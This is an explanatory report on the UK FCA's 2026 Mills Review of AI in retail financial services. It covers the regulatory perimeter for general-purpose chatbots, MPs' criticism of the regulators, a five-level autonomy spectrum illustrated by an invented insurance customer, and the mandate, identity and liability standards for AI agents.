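# The FCA's Mills Review and the question of regulating general-purpose AI models

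## What the Mills Review is and how the FCA regulates

The Mills Review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), is a 147-page report on how artificial intelligence could change retail financial services in the United Kingdom by 2030 and beyond. Retail financial services are those provided to individuals and small firms, such as bank accounts, loans, mortgages, insurance, pensions and investments. Sheldon Mills led the Review as an executive director of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave. The FCA published it on 6 July 2026, as he was leaving. The Review found the rules for banks, insurers and other authorised firms broadly sound. Mills was less sure about what happens outside those firms, where people now ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about savings, debts and pensions. These tools are mostly outside the FCA's powers,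 and he asked the FCA to examine whether the boundary of those powers is still in the right place.

### Who regulates what

Several public bodies share the work. The FCA supervises conduct, meaning how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Its statutory objectives are to protect consumers, preserve the integrity of markets and promote competition, with a secondary objective of supporting the UK economy's growth and international competitiveness. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks, insurers and the largest investment firms are financially sound, so a high-street bank answers to both regulators. The Bank of England also monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. According to a table of responsibilities by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, is responsible for the legislation and decides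 which outside suppliers count as "critical third parties", which the regulators can then oversee. The UK has no dedicated AI regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office handles data protection questions raised by AI, and the Competition and Markets Authority has its own powers over large digital platforms.

The regulatory perimeter determines what the FCA can police. The Treasury sets it by specifying in law which activities need FCA authorisation. The FCA publishes guidance on how it interprets that law and can recommend changes, but it cannot change the perimeter itself. A business falls inside the perimeter if it carries on a specified activity, such as advising or arranging a deal, in relation to a specified product, and does so "by way of business", which Mills defines as continuously and for commercial purposes. This applies whether the business is, in his words, "a bank, an insurer,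 a technology firm or even a dentist", and whatever technology it uses. A firm whose software recommends a particular pension to a particular customer faces the same legal tests as a firm that employs a human adviser to do it.

The same AI model can therefore be used both inside and outside the FCA's remit. If a bank builds a model into its customer service, the bank is accountable to the FCA for what the model tells customers. But when a customer asks a chatbot the same question at home, there may be no authorised firm involved. In either case, building the model does not by itself bring a company under FCA supervision. In the engagement paper that opened the Review, Mills wrote that the FCA "is not responsible for wider oversight of AI or model providers".

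The FCA relies more on broad standards than on technical rules for activities inside its regulatory perimeter. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals personally accountable for defined areas of a firm. Both apply whatever tools the firm uses. The FCA plans no AI-specific regulation on top of them, a position it repeated in January 2026 when it announced the Review in *Mills Review to consider how AI will reshape retail financial services*.

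Customers of an authorised firm also have redress, meaning they can complain and seek compensation. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and firms and can order a firm to pay. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays customers, within limits, when an authorised firm has collapsed and cannot pay its debts. Someone who loses money after following a general-purpose chatbot normally has neither protection, and most people in the Review's survey did not know this. Ordinary consumer law may help in some cases. Mills cites a 2025 discussion paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. The paper found that the effectiveness of consumer law against AI-related harm depends on context and that the law may need reform.

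### The AI terms

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on large and varied data that people can use for many tasks, including some its developers did not foresee. The most relevant kind here is the large language model (LLM), which works with text. Mills calls these "general-purpose LLMs". OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models.

Financial firms used AI long before general-purpose models existed. Their older systems mostly did one defined job, such as scoring a loan application or flagging a suspicious payment, and behaved fairly predictably once in use. General-purpose models are more flexible, but their reliability is harder to guarantee. They can give plausible but false answers, known as hallucinations, and can answer two similar questions differently. This inconsistency is tolerable when drafting a letter but awkward for a lender that may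 have to show why it treated one applicant differently from another.

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal with some independence. A chatbot asked about savings might explain which accounts pay more, while an agent could also open one and move the money. Mills gives the example of a request to find and book a train from London to Cardiff this evening. The agent checks the user's diary, works out whether they can get to Paddington station in time, and pays for the ticket using permissions they have already granted. Software sellers have stretched the word to cover old rules-based systems with little independence, but Mills reserves it for systems that choose their own methods and tools and judge when to consult a person. Independence is a matter of degree, and much of his analysis uses a five-level scale to describe it.

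### How the Review came about

The review was public by November 2025, according to Health & Protection's *FCA launches Mills Review considering impact of AI on retail financial services*. The FCA's Board had commissioned it. Mills had spent seven years at the FCA and was the executive responsible for delivering the Consumer Duty, and he writes in his foreword that he "was proud to help build" it. He therefore knew the rules unusually well, but he had also helped to make the framework he judged sound.

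The FCA formally launched the Review on 26 January 2026, six days after a committee of MPs concluded that the FCA and its fellow authorities were not doing enough about AI risk. Lewis Silkin's *FCA launches review about how AI will reshape retail financial services* (2026) pointed out this timing to the law firm's clients. The November reports suggest that the Review did not start as a response to the MPs' conclusion, although their inquiry was already well under way by then.

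Mills began with an engagement paper in which he asked for views on how AI might develop and how that could affect firms, markets, consumers and regulators. He excluded wholesale markets, where financial institutions deal with one another, and wider social effects such as job losses, except where they affect retail customers. He also wrote that it would be "premature" to recommend major changes to regulation or law. Respondents had about four weeks to reply, until 24 February.

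The review received 140 written submissions from people and organisations that chose to reply. The annex summarising them includes some odd statistics, such as that "around 41% of technology providers" expected rapid progress, with no indication of how many providers that was. The submissions are better evidence of what concerned the industry than of how common any particular view was.

The consumer research was more systematic. FCA researchers ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds between 10 and 18 March, mixing regular AI users with people who had barely tried it, and showed them examples of how AI might handle money in future. The polling company Yonder Consulting then surveyed 5,026 people with a day-to-day bank account, which about 98% of UK adults hold, between 21 and 29 April. Yonder set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing tenure and internet ability, but it used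 an online panel, and such panels often miss people who are seldom online. Some of the survey's best-known questions were also about services that respondents had to imagine. Mills's team also compared how other countries approach AI in finance, and held meetings and roundtables in the UK and abroad.

Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models, meaning models at the leading edge of capability, between starting work in late 2025 and finishing. He writes that "the ground shifted as we worked", and this seems to have changed his position. In January he thought it premature to recommend major legal change, but by July he was suggesting that, in the longer term, the FCA consider asking the government for more powers.

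### What Mills foresees and recommends

Mills expects advancing AI capability to cause four shifts. Firms will move from using AI for single tasks to embedding it in almost every function, including underwriting and complaints. Consumers will increasingly leave the steps of choosing and using a product to AI agents acting on their behalf. Competition will change as whoever controls the AI that consumers consult gains influence over which products they see, and as firms come to depend on a few technology suppliers. Financial crime and cyber risk will also change as both attack and defence get faster.

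Mills presents these as forecasts. He does not assume that AI will match human ability in every area by 2030, and he expects few parts of finance to become fully autonomous. His evidence for rapid change includes research by METR, an AI evaluation group, which found that the length of software task leading models could complete unaided about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. But managing pensions is different from writing software, and people would want a system moving their savings to succeed far more than half the time.

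Mills expects AI to speed up existing types of fraud more than it creates new ones. Cloned voices, synthetic identities and realistic fake content make scams cheaper to produce and harder to spot, and the harm can spread between banks, telecoms companies, online platforms and payment systems faster than they can coordinate. On cyber security, he points to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the model could exploit weakly protected systems, but the institute could not say whether it would get into well-defended ones. Mills thinks it reasonable to assume that such abilities will be widely available by 2030. He wants firms to fix their basic security, share warning signs sooner and use AI to defend themselves. He does not estimate the likely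 losses.

His seven priority recommendations are for the FCA to consider:

1. **Perimeter:** reviewing the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose models outside the regulatory perimeter.
2. **Coordination:** working more closely with other UK authorities and foreign regulators on AI risks that spread across firms.
3. **Autonomy:** tracking how far firms and consumers delegate decisions to AI, and clarifying how existing rules then apply.
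4. **AI Lab:** expanding the unit it set up in 2024 to work with firms on AI, so that it can assess models and systems for itself.
5. **Agentic finance:** leading work on how AI agents are to prove their identity and authority, and on who is liable for what they do.
6. **Supervision:** building AI tools to monitor firms and the wider market, with human supervisors still taking the decisions.
7. **Public service:** bringing together partners to develop a free, trustworthy AI service for financial information and guidance.

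### What force the Review has

The Review is advice to the FCA's Board. It creates no rules and places no obligations on firms or AI companies. Mills writes in his foreword that decisions on the recommendations "rest with the FCA Board and Executive" (the Executive is the FCA's senior management). The FCA's web page for the Review, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), also lists the recommendations as matters for the Board to consider.

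The Board had seen a draft before publication. According to the minutes of its 25 June meeting (FCA, 2026), members "noted" the draft, acknowledged its value and agreed that they needed to reflect further. They told the Executive to study the recommendations over the summer, then return to the Board to agree how to take them forward. In the FCA press release of 6 July, Ashley Alder, the FCA's Chair, thanked Mills warmly and said the recommendations built on work already in progress, but he also did not commit the FCA to any of them.

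The Mills Review states that the FCA "should consider" reviewing the regulatory perimeter within three to six months. Some readers took this as a commitment. For example, A&O Shearman's summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), states that the FCA "will review the regulatory perimeter within three to six months".

The news coverage went further than the Review. The technology site The Next Web ran Stanciuc (2026) under the headline *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*. The Reuters reporter Phoebe Seers also opened by saying that Britain needed to review whether such models should be regulated, though she gave the narrower recommendation further down. In the Review, Mills addresses the FCA and proposes a study of how people use these models for their finances and what follows from it. The FCA could respond to the findings by amending its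 guidance, recommending that the government change the regulatory perimeter, or leaving things as they are. Direct regulation of the models is at most a possible outcome of that process.

The stronger version in the headlines comes partly from Mills himself, who was more guarded in the report he gave to the Board than in an interview with the Financial Times. His remarks first appeared in that interview, which he gave before the Review was published. FStech's *UK watchdog seeks stronger AI powers for financial services oversight*, a trade-press summary, credits the newspaper and describes the report as still "due on Monday". Ars Technica carried the Financial Times story that Monday, 6 July, as *UK regulator warns of "arms race" to keep up with AI use* (2026). In that story, Mills called on the UK authorities to examine whether their rules should cover the use of chatbots such as ChatGPT,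 Claude and Gemini, and said that the FCA would need greater powers.

If what a chatbot does already counts as a regulated activity, the FCA can act under existing law. Otherwise, the Board would first have to accept the recommendation, and the FCA would have to carry out the study and find a gap that new guidance could not close. The Treasury would then have to agree and put legislation before Parliament.

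## MPs' criticism that regulators were waiting too long

The FCA launched the Mills Review in January 2026, just after the House of Commons Treasury Committee had accused it of doing too little about AI. The committee is a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. On 20 January, it published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (its *15th Report*, 2026), in which the MPs wrote that all three authorities were taking a "wait-and-see approach" that left consumers and the financial system open to potentially serious harm.

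The inquiry had lasted almost a year. It opened on 3 February 2025, according to Parliament's list of its papers, *AI in financial services* (Treasury Committee, 2025). The MPs heard from financial firms and academics, wrote to AI providers in September, and questioned officials from the FCA and the Bank on 15 October. The disagreement between the MPs and the regulators is clearest in the transcript of that hearing, *Oral evidence* (Treasury Committee, 2025).

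### Waiting and regulating by principles

The committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, asked the officials whether they knew what they were looking for or were "waiting for something to go wrong" before they acted.

David Geale, who ran payments and digital finance at the FCA, replied that he would not expect his supervisors to examine a firm's model, because "they are not coders". Under the Consumer Duty, a firm has to decide what outcome a product should deliver, test whether customers get it, and be able to prove it. The FCA can then look at the design, the results and the controls, whether software or a human adviser does the work. Geale thought prescriptive rules would miss things in a fast-moving field. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said that if the FCA had written AI rules earlier, it might now be thinking about changing them.

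This was a reasonable defence of principles, but Hillier had asked about timing. Principles-based regulation means that the regulator sets the result and leaves the method to the firm, whereas "wait and see" describes when the regulator acts. A regulator with broad principles can still act early, for instance by publishing worked examples or demanding data before anyone complains. Detailed rules don't guarantee early action either, since a regulator can leave them unenforced until after a scandal.

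Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), came closest to describing the approach the MPs objected to. He called the systemic risks from AI "hypothetical future worlds" and said the job for now was to monitor them and then respond. That may be sensible for a committee that looks for threats to the whole financial system, but it is harder to justify for a conduct regulator, because AI can harm individual customers without threatening a bank.

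The FCA had already taken some steps on AI. In 2024 it published an AI Update explaining how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to AI. In 2025 it opened the Supercharged Sandbox, where firms can experiment with synthetic data and Nvidia software, and AI Live Testing, for firms with more developed products. It also published advice for consumers on using AI tools for investment research, as the minister Baroness Lloyd noted in a parliamentary answer, *Financial Services* (2026).

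These testing schemes gave the FCA a close view of a few firms. Rusu told the MPs that more than 132 firms had applied to the sandbox and about 50 to live testing, and that the FCA accepted around 30% of applicants. At that rate, about 55 of the roughly 50,000 firms the FCA regulates would get in. Those firms would also have volunteered for scrutiny, so they are probably not the most worrying ones.

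### The committee's case

The MPs were worried partly because AI was already so widely used. Around three-quarters of UK financial firms used it, up from just over half a few years earlier, according to *AI Champions appointed to help City safely seize AI opportunities*, a Treasury press release issued on the same day as the MPs' report. That figure does not measure how much firms relied on AI. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank, told the committee that firms classed roughly 70% of their uses as low-impact.

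He was less reassuring about how well firms understood their models. Citing a joint survey by the Bank and the FCA, he said only 34% of managements felt they fully understood them. Later in the hearing he gave 34% as the share *without* full understanding. The first version is more likely, because Hall said 46% reported only partial understanding.

The MPs asked the officials about several possible harms. John Glen was concerned that insurers and lenders could use AI to infer more about people and exclude those unlikely to be profitable. John Grady asked how a firm could explain a decision if even a model's builders did not fully know how it worked. Bobby Dean imagined a life insurer raising someone's premium because they had walked less that month, which he thought was probably legal. Members also asked about cyber attacks, the banks' dependence on a few American technology companies, and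 trading models that might all sell at once.

Another concern was whether existing rules told firms clearly enough what to do. Geale said that "I did not understand it" is no defence for a manager accountable under the Senior Managers Regime. Hall said that how much a manager must understand depends on the risk, with almost full understanding needed for important uses. A bank executive deciding whether to approve a lending model would still not know how much the FCA expected them to understand.

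The committee made three main demands:

- **Guidance:** The FCA should explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).
- **Stress tests:** The Bank and the FCA should run AI-specific stress tests, exercises that check whether firms could cope with a severe shock.
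- **Suppliers:** The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. The FPC should monitor progress and, if necessary, make a formal recommendation to speed it up.

None of these demands required a new AI law. They were therefore compatible with the view of the PFS (2026), a professional body for financial advisers, which welcomed the report but insisted that good governance could deal with the risks without AI-specific regulation.

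### What the authorities agreed to do

The Treasury Committee published the official replies on 16 April 2026 as its *7th Special Report* (2026). The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label, as Wiles (2026) reported in *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*. They were more accommodating on the specific demands.

The FCA partly accepted the demand for guidance. According to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, it told the MPs that its approach had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because of the nature of the technology, but it agreed to share examples of best practice. By July it was promising to publish material on good and poor practice later in the year, according to PwC's *Transcript* of a briefing on AI regulation. Examples could help firms a good deal, but a senior manager may still not know how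 much understanding is enough. The FCA also told the committee that the Mills Review would add to its evidence. Mills later left the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime unchanged.

The Bank accepted the case for stress testing without promising a separate AI test. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden (2026), wrote that staff were analysing a range of AI scenarios to inform the Bank's wider stress tests and working to add AI to cyber and operational exercises. They were also working with foreign counterparts to simulate how AI trading agents might herd, meaning buy or sell together and make a market shock worse. This went further than Hall had in October, when he told MPs that the Bank had run a system-wide stress test, though not on AI, and could add an AI scenario in future. Breeden had already discussed AI stress testing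 in a speech in October 2024.

Much of the rest of her letter lists surveys, roundtables, working groups and research. These help the Bank understand AI, but few change what banks must do. The main exception is a set of principles from 2023 on how banks should manage the risks of their models, which the Bank wrote partly with AI in mind and planned to build on in 2026.

The Treasury said it was gathering evidence on suppliers and expected to make its first designation decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Hillier credited the Bank with "grasping the nettle to some extent" but said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". The Treasury then beat the committee's deadline, designating Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle on 10 July, as the trade body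 techUK noted in *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026).

### The government's AI champions

On the day the MPs published their criticism, the government appointed two AI champions for financial services: Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank, and Rohit Dhawan, head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group. Despite the timing, the appointments were not a reply to the committee. According to the *Financial Services AI Champions Terms of Reference*, the government had committed to them in July 2025, following a recommendation in its AI Opportunities Action Plan.

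The champions' job was to speed up safe adoption and advise ministers on where AI could help the sector grow. They were unpaid, reported to the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby, and were appointed until 30 September 2026. Both worked for banks with an interest in their advice, but their terms of appointment required them to declare conflicts and withdraw from matters in which they had a financial stake. Some experts supported the appointments but wanted more than two champions, Computer Weekly reported.

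Rees and Dhawan's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) came out on 14 July, eight days after the Mills Review. They reported strong support among firms for the regulators' principles-based approach and recommended keeping it. But firms were still asking how the principles applied in practice, particularly on the Consumer Duty, explainability and accountability. Guidance was scattered, and smaller firms found it hard to get help from the regulators. Rees and Dhawan proposed collecting the guidance in one place. They also asked the FCA to review the effects of advice-like answers from general-purpose models, much as Mills had.

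Their plan also shows how uncertain the adoption figures are. The widely quoted 75% comes from the survey the Bank and the FCA published in 2024. A government survey in early 2025 found only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Part of the gap may come from differences in the firms surveyed, since large firms have adopted AI much faster than small ones.

The government accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to the official notice of publication, *AI Adoption Plan* (2026). Rachel Reeves, the chancellor who published the plan, left office within days in a change of government. On 22 July techUK still expected the work to continue.

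### How fair was the charge?

The committee's call for guidance was its best-supported criticism, because firms had been raising the matter for years. When the Bank and the FCA consulted them in 2022, many saw no regulatory barrier to using AI responsibly, but respondents also said that live guidance or examples of best practice could help. McCahon's *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence* (2025), submitted for the banks' trade body UK Finance, supported the UK's approach, describing it as "based around guidance and outcomes". The champions heard similar requests in 2026. These firms wanted to know how the existing rules worked and had no obvious interest in heavier regulation. By steering away from guidance, the FCA was not explaining those rules well enough.

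The evidence that AI was already harming customers was much weaker. Geale told the MPs that FCA research on insurance had found no evidence of systemic bias, although the FCA planned more work on how insurers use AI in pricing. He knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management did not have its AI under control. The closest example he gave was enforcement against a high-cost lender that did not adequately understand its algorithm. He also said third parties had caused around 38% of recent outages, but that figure covers technology suppliers in general.

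It is unclear how reassuring this is. The FCA looks for problems partly through complaints and Ombudsman cases, which work well when customers can tell that something has gone wrong. But a customer who gets an unfairly high premium from an algorithm usually cannot see what other customers were offered, so has no reason to complain. Glen asked whether the FCA published data that would let outsiders judge whether things were getting better or worse. Geale and Rusu pointed to research papers on insurance and mortgages, which are useful but fall well short of regular monitoring.

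The warnings about financial stability were forecasts, as the regulators acknowledged. In April 2026 the FPC still judged that firms were not using advanced AI in ways that threatened the system, though it expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". Whether it makes sense to wait depends on how quickly the authorities can act when such a risk arrives, and their record on technology suppliers is not encouraging. According to Mutton, the FPC concluded in 2021 that dependence on these suppliers was a material issue for financial stability. The new powers came into force in 2024, and the Treasury first used them in July 2026, about five years after the FPC's conclusion.

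In October 2025 Rusu acknowledged that AI was making cyber attacks faster and more sophisticated, but she described the changes she was seeing in security technology as incremental. Within six months, by the week the official replies came out, large UK banks were in talks with regulators and security agencies about Anthropic's Mythos model and the decades-old software flaws it had found. Hillier cited Mythos as a reason for regulators to be more proactive. Her committee wrote to the FCA again in June, in *Correspondence to FCA on frontier AI models* (2026).

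The MPs' three demands would have done little about people taking financial advice from ChatGPT at home. Guidance and stress tests apply to authorised firms, and supplier designation is about whether those firms' services would survive a failure, so it does not cover what a chatbot tells the public. The FCA had mostly looked to others to deal with that problem. Geale said the FCA could raise risks outside its remit with the government, including through its perimeter report. The FCA's reply to the committee welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act and promised to work with Ofcom, the communications regulator. But that Act is mainly about illegal content and protecting children, and it would not obviously help someone who got a bad answer about their pension.

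## Five levels of handing financial decisions to AI

A bad answer about a pension does little damage until someone acts on it. Mills's autonomy spectrum is a way of describing who does the acting. It has five levels, each named after the role left to the person:

1. Operator: the person does the task and uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise a product's terms.
2. Collaborator: the person and the AI plan and work together, for instance on a comparison of savings accounts.
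3. Consultant: the AI leads and asks the person for guidance, for instance about what they want from a switch.
4. Approver: the AI prepares an action, such as a transfer, and the person signs it off.
5. Observer: the AI acts within limits agreed beforehand, and the person checks afterwards what it did.

Mills does not expect every use of AI to reach the highest level, and he thinks full autonomy would be a poor fit for UK regulation and public preferences.

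### Where the levels came from

Engineers have ranked machines in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and cites the levels now used for self-driving cars as a later example. Mills took his version from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, researchers at the University of Washington. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

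They mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice. To show this, they describe how one agent would behave at each level, keeping its model, tools and research question the same and changing only the user's role. They also separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly what an agent has the means to do. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, so it is unlikely to lose anyone's savings.

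Mills kept the five roles, their order and the idea of classifying AI by what the user does, but his top level leaves the user more control. The observer described by Feng and colleagues can only read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch. Mills's observer sets limits in advance and can step in when the system goes outside them. Mills also treats advancing capability as the main force moving finance along the spectrum, whereas Feng and colleagues warn against assuming that capability inevitably leads to autonomy. The two views are compatible, since better models make firms more willing to delegate. But if a firm chooses how much to delegate, the FCA can ask it to justify that choice.

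He leaves out the essay's main policy proposal, a certificate from an independent body stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. He also says the FCA's AI Lab should not become a certifier.

Mills describes the third level inconsistently. In one place it is "AI leads, human gives guidance", which matches the essay. In his table for firms it is "AI recommends, human decides", which makes the AI the consultant. The two are easy to mix up because existing scales differ. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one in which the AI is the consultant and another in which the user is.

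Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. If a lender that already assesses loan applications automatically replaces its scoring formula with an AI model, Mills counts little change in autonomy, because no employee's role has changed. The spectrum therefore does not measure how much is at stake. The lender's position on it would barely change even if the new model unfairly turned down thousands of people with no human looking at any of their cases.

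### One insurance policy at five levels

The Mills Review briefly describes a consumer who asks an AI agent whether they are paying too much for insurance and ends up letting it switch their policy. An invented customer, Anna, whose home insurance is due for renewal, illustrates what changes between the question and the switch.

At the operator level, Anna asks a chatbot what her policy says about leaving the house empty, but makes every decision herself. If the chatbot misreads the clause, she might go away for two months wrongly believing that her insurer would pay for a burst pipe. The insurer is responsible for its own documents but not for a general-purpose chatbot's reading of them, so she would probably have nobody in the financial system to complain to.

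As a collaborator, Anna compares policies with the AI. She pastes in quotes, mentions an expensive bicycle and rules out an insurer she dislikes. She still makes the choice, but only from the policies she sees. Mills warns that a comparison can appear to cover the whole market when commercial deals or missing technical links have narrowed it. If an authorised comparison site runs the tool, Anna can hold the site to account for that.

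At the third level, the agent takes over the planning. It works out when to switch and asks whether Anna would prefer a lower premium or a lower excess, the part of any claim she pays herself. She still picks the policy, though the agent has framed the choice. It may never ask whether she rents out a room, which could affect her cover. If the policy then turns out to be unsuitable, she and the agent's supplier can each say the other should have brought up the room.

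Next, the agent fills in the application and Anna only has to approve it. Suppose the agent wrongly states that she has never made a claim, and she taps "confirm" without reading the form. Her new insurer may later refuse to pay out, and both the insurer and the agent's supplier can then cite her approval against her.

As an observer, Anna finds out about the switch afterwards, if she reads the log. Her last decision was to set the limits, perhaps a year earlier. The agent could cancel the old policy a day too early, or drop accidental damage cover to save £30, and she might not notice until she needed to claim.

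Responsibility at this point would depend heavily on who supplied the agent. In a table of possible liability holders, Mills names the bank if the agent is part of a bank's app. If a comparison platform runs the agent, he suggests that the platform could be liable for steering the customer to a product and the provider for the product itself. But if customers choose the agent themselves, he assigns responsibility for the steering to them. Anna could therefore bear the loss from a bad choice she had no part in making. No court has tested these suggestions. In the United States, the investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let customers connect their own agents to trade for them.

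### Where the rules come under strain

Mills then uses a table, Figure 16, to assess five parts of the regulatory framework at each of the five levels. The second row is operational resilience, which covers the rules on keeping important services running through disruption.

| | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point |
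| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Pressure point | Possible system-level failure |
| Regulatory perimeter | Effective | More complex | Emerging pressure point | Pressure point | Possible mismatch |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point | Possible regulatory arbitrage |
| Consumer Duty | Effective | Effective | Effective | More complex | Pressure point |

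The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty keep working at the highest levels of delegation, probably because both start from an authorised firm that remains accountable. The regulatory perimeter comes under strain earlier because a chatbot company outside it can influence people's choices well before any AI agent handles their money. Operational resilience becomes more complex from the first level, since even firms that use AI only as a simple tool may all depend on the same few suppliers.

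The resilience row also shows a weakness in the method. The table's headings describe the human's role, but its contents partly track how widespread AI has become. Dependence on a supplier grows with the number of firms using it and the importance of the work. If a thousand firms used one model only to summarise documents, an outage would still hit them all at once. Greater autonomy could make the failure spread faster, but it does not create the dependence.

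The verdicts are Mills's judgements, informed by what firms and others told him, and he gives no scoring rule for them. Most of his explanations for the three higher levels describe what "may" happen. He later simplifies the verdicts, writing in his recommendations chapter that existing regulatory levers work effectively at the first three levels, although his table shows the perimeter under emerging pressure at the third. The law firm Slaughter and May thought Mills's use of the spectrum pushed the UK's reliance on existing rules "to its limit".

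### What an agent needs before it can act

Mills distinguishes agentic payments, which an AI agent starts or completes for someone, from agentic finance, which also includes finding products, managing savings and debts, switching providers and making complaints. Agentic payments are further ahead. Mills cites a week in February 2026 when the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million transactions started by agents. According to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, all four global card schemes have launched frameworks for agents, with competing approaches to identifying agents.

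Annex VII of the Review lists six things agentic finance would need, the first of which is data. An agent must know what Anna wants, what products are on the market and what happened after it acted. If it misunderstands what Anna wants, it will competently pursue the wrong goal. Product data is patchy because there is no universal catalogue of financial products that software can read.

The agent also needs an identity. An insurer must know that Anna is who she claims to be and that the agent acts for her. The UK has no official definition of an agent's identity and no register of the companies that operate agents, so a firm may not be able to tell a genuine agent from an impostor. Existing technical standards only partly help. For example, the Model Context Protocol, a popular open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, lacks strong identity guarantees and clear ways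 to record what a customer has authorised.

The mandate is the authority that Anna gives the agent. Mills wants it to cover only certain actions and wants Anna to be able to withdraw it. Open Banking, which lets people allow other firms to see their bank accounts and make payments from them, already has consents with limits. But it is designed for a person to click "approve", which does not suit an agent that may act weeks later.

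Payment rules raise the same difficulty. When a user starts an electronic payment, UK payment firms must apply strong customer authentication, which usually means two separate proofs of identity. The law firm Freshfields (2026) says payment firms need to work out how to verify an agent and check that its payments match the payer's instructions.

The remaining needs are clear liability and an audit trail. Mills argues that if a bank cannot tell who would pay for an agent's mistake, it will rationally ask the customer to confirm every step. Anna would then be back at the approver level, however good her agent was. The audit trail has to show what the agent did, on whose authority and with what result. Customers need it for complaints, and the FCA could use it to spot the same fault across many firms.

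### What happens when the agent overspends

Suppose Anna gives her agent a mandate to switch her home insurance once, between 1 and 20 March. The new policy must keep flood cover and cost no more than £450 for the year, including extras. Anna can cancel the mandate at any time. The agent finds a policy for £436 and adds legal expenses cover for £24, which brings the total to £460, £10 over her limit.

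If the limit is set only in the agent, nothing outside the agent will stop the payment. The bank receives a request for £460 from an agent that Anna has connected to her account, and pays it. If the limit is also set at the bank, the bank can refuse. The agent must then drop the extra cover or ask Anna, and the mistake costs her nothing as long as her old policy is still running.

Once the money has gone, the argument is harder to settle. Anna can say she never authorised £460, while the insurer can say it sold a valid policy to an agent that appeared to act for her. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, considers it unclear whether liability for an agent's errors lies with the consumer who deployed it, its developer or someone else. A good audit trail would show what happened, but it wouldn't settle who should pay. The size of Anna's loss is also debatable, as it could be the £10 above her limit,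 the £24 for cover she did not ask for, or the whole £460.

A spending limit would also miss a more serious breach, such as the agent buying a £390 policy with no flood cover. The bank would let the payment through because the amount is acceptable and the insurer is genuine. The insurer would also need to be able to read the mandate to enforce the requirement for flood cover. Cancellation poses a similar problem. If Anna withdraws her permission on 5 March, the bank and the insurer need to know before the agent tries to buy on 6 March, but Mills warns that revocation currently risks working differently on each platform.

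### Standards for agents, and what the UK has done since

Recommendation 5, on agentic finance, is Mills's answer to these problems. He wants a trusted framework in which mandates have a verifiable scope, limits and a means of cancellation, and he gives four ways to develop it:

1. Write a trusted agent protocol, a common set of requirements that firms would follow when building agents.
2. Develop the standards within Open Finance, which would extend Open Banking's data sharing to products such as savings, investments, pensions and insurance.
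3. Work on shared principles with international standard-setters.
4. Build a protocol for several sectors or the whole economy with other UK regulators.

Mills prefers the second option. The FCA already has an Open Finance roadmap, and standards developed under it could reach many firms across several markets. An industry committee would write them with the regulator's input. He sees large benefits in the economy-wide version but recognises that it may exceed the FCA's powers or capacity.

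Mills says the drawback of his choice is the time it would take. The roadmap runs to 2030, according to The Payments Association, and that is also when Mills thinks agents may be moving money across retail finance. Anna could have an agent well before her insurer has a standard for dealing with it. This is probably why he adds that the FCA could pursue the first option alongside the second or before it. Easier data sharing could also help large technology companies more than small financial ones, since the large technology companies already have the users and the AI. Mills notes that the French bank Crédit Mutuel called a similar EU proposal a Trojan horse for big tech.

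Work on payments had begun before the Review came out. In March 2026 the FCA published its priorities for payments and promised to consider whether agentic payments needed changes to regulation, Payment Expert (2026) reported. In July HM Treasury published its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). The Treasury wants the UK to lead the world in agentic payments, and had already committed to start removing the authentication rules from legislation so that the FCA could write more flexible ones. It also sought views on liability for agents' payments, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting. The consultation closed on 6 October, Linklaters noted. In their AI adoption plan, published on the same day as the consultation, Rees and Dhawan gave a trust framework for agentic payments "high" priority, Pinsent Masons reported.

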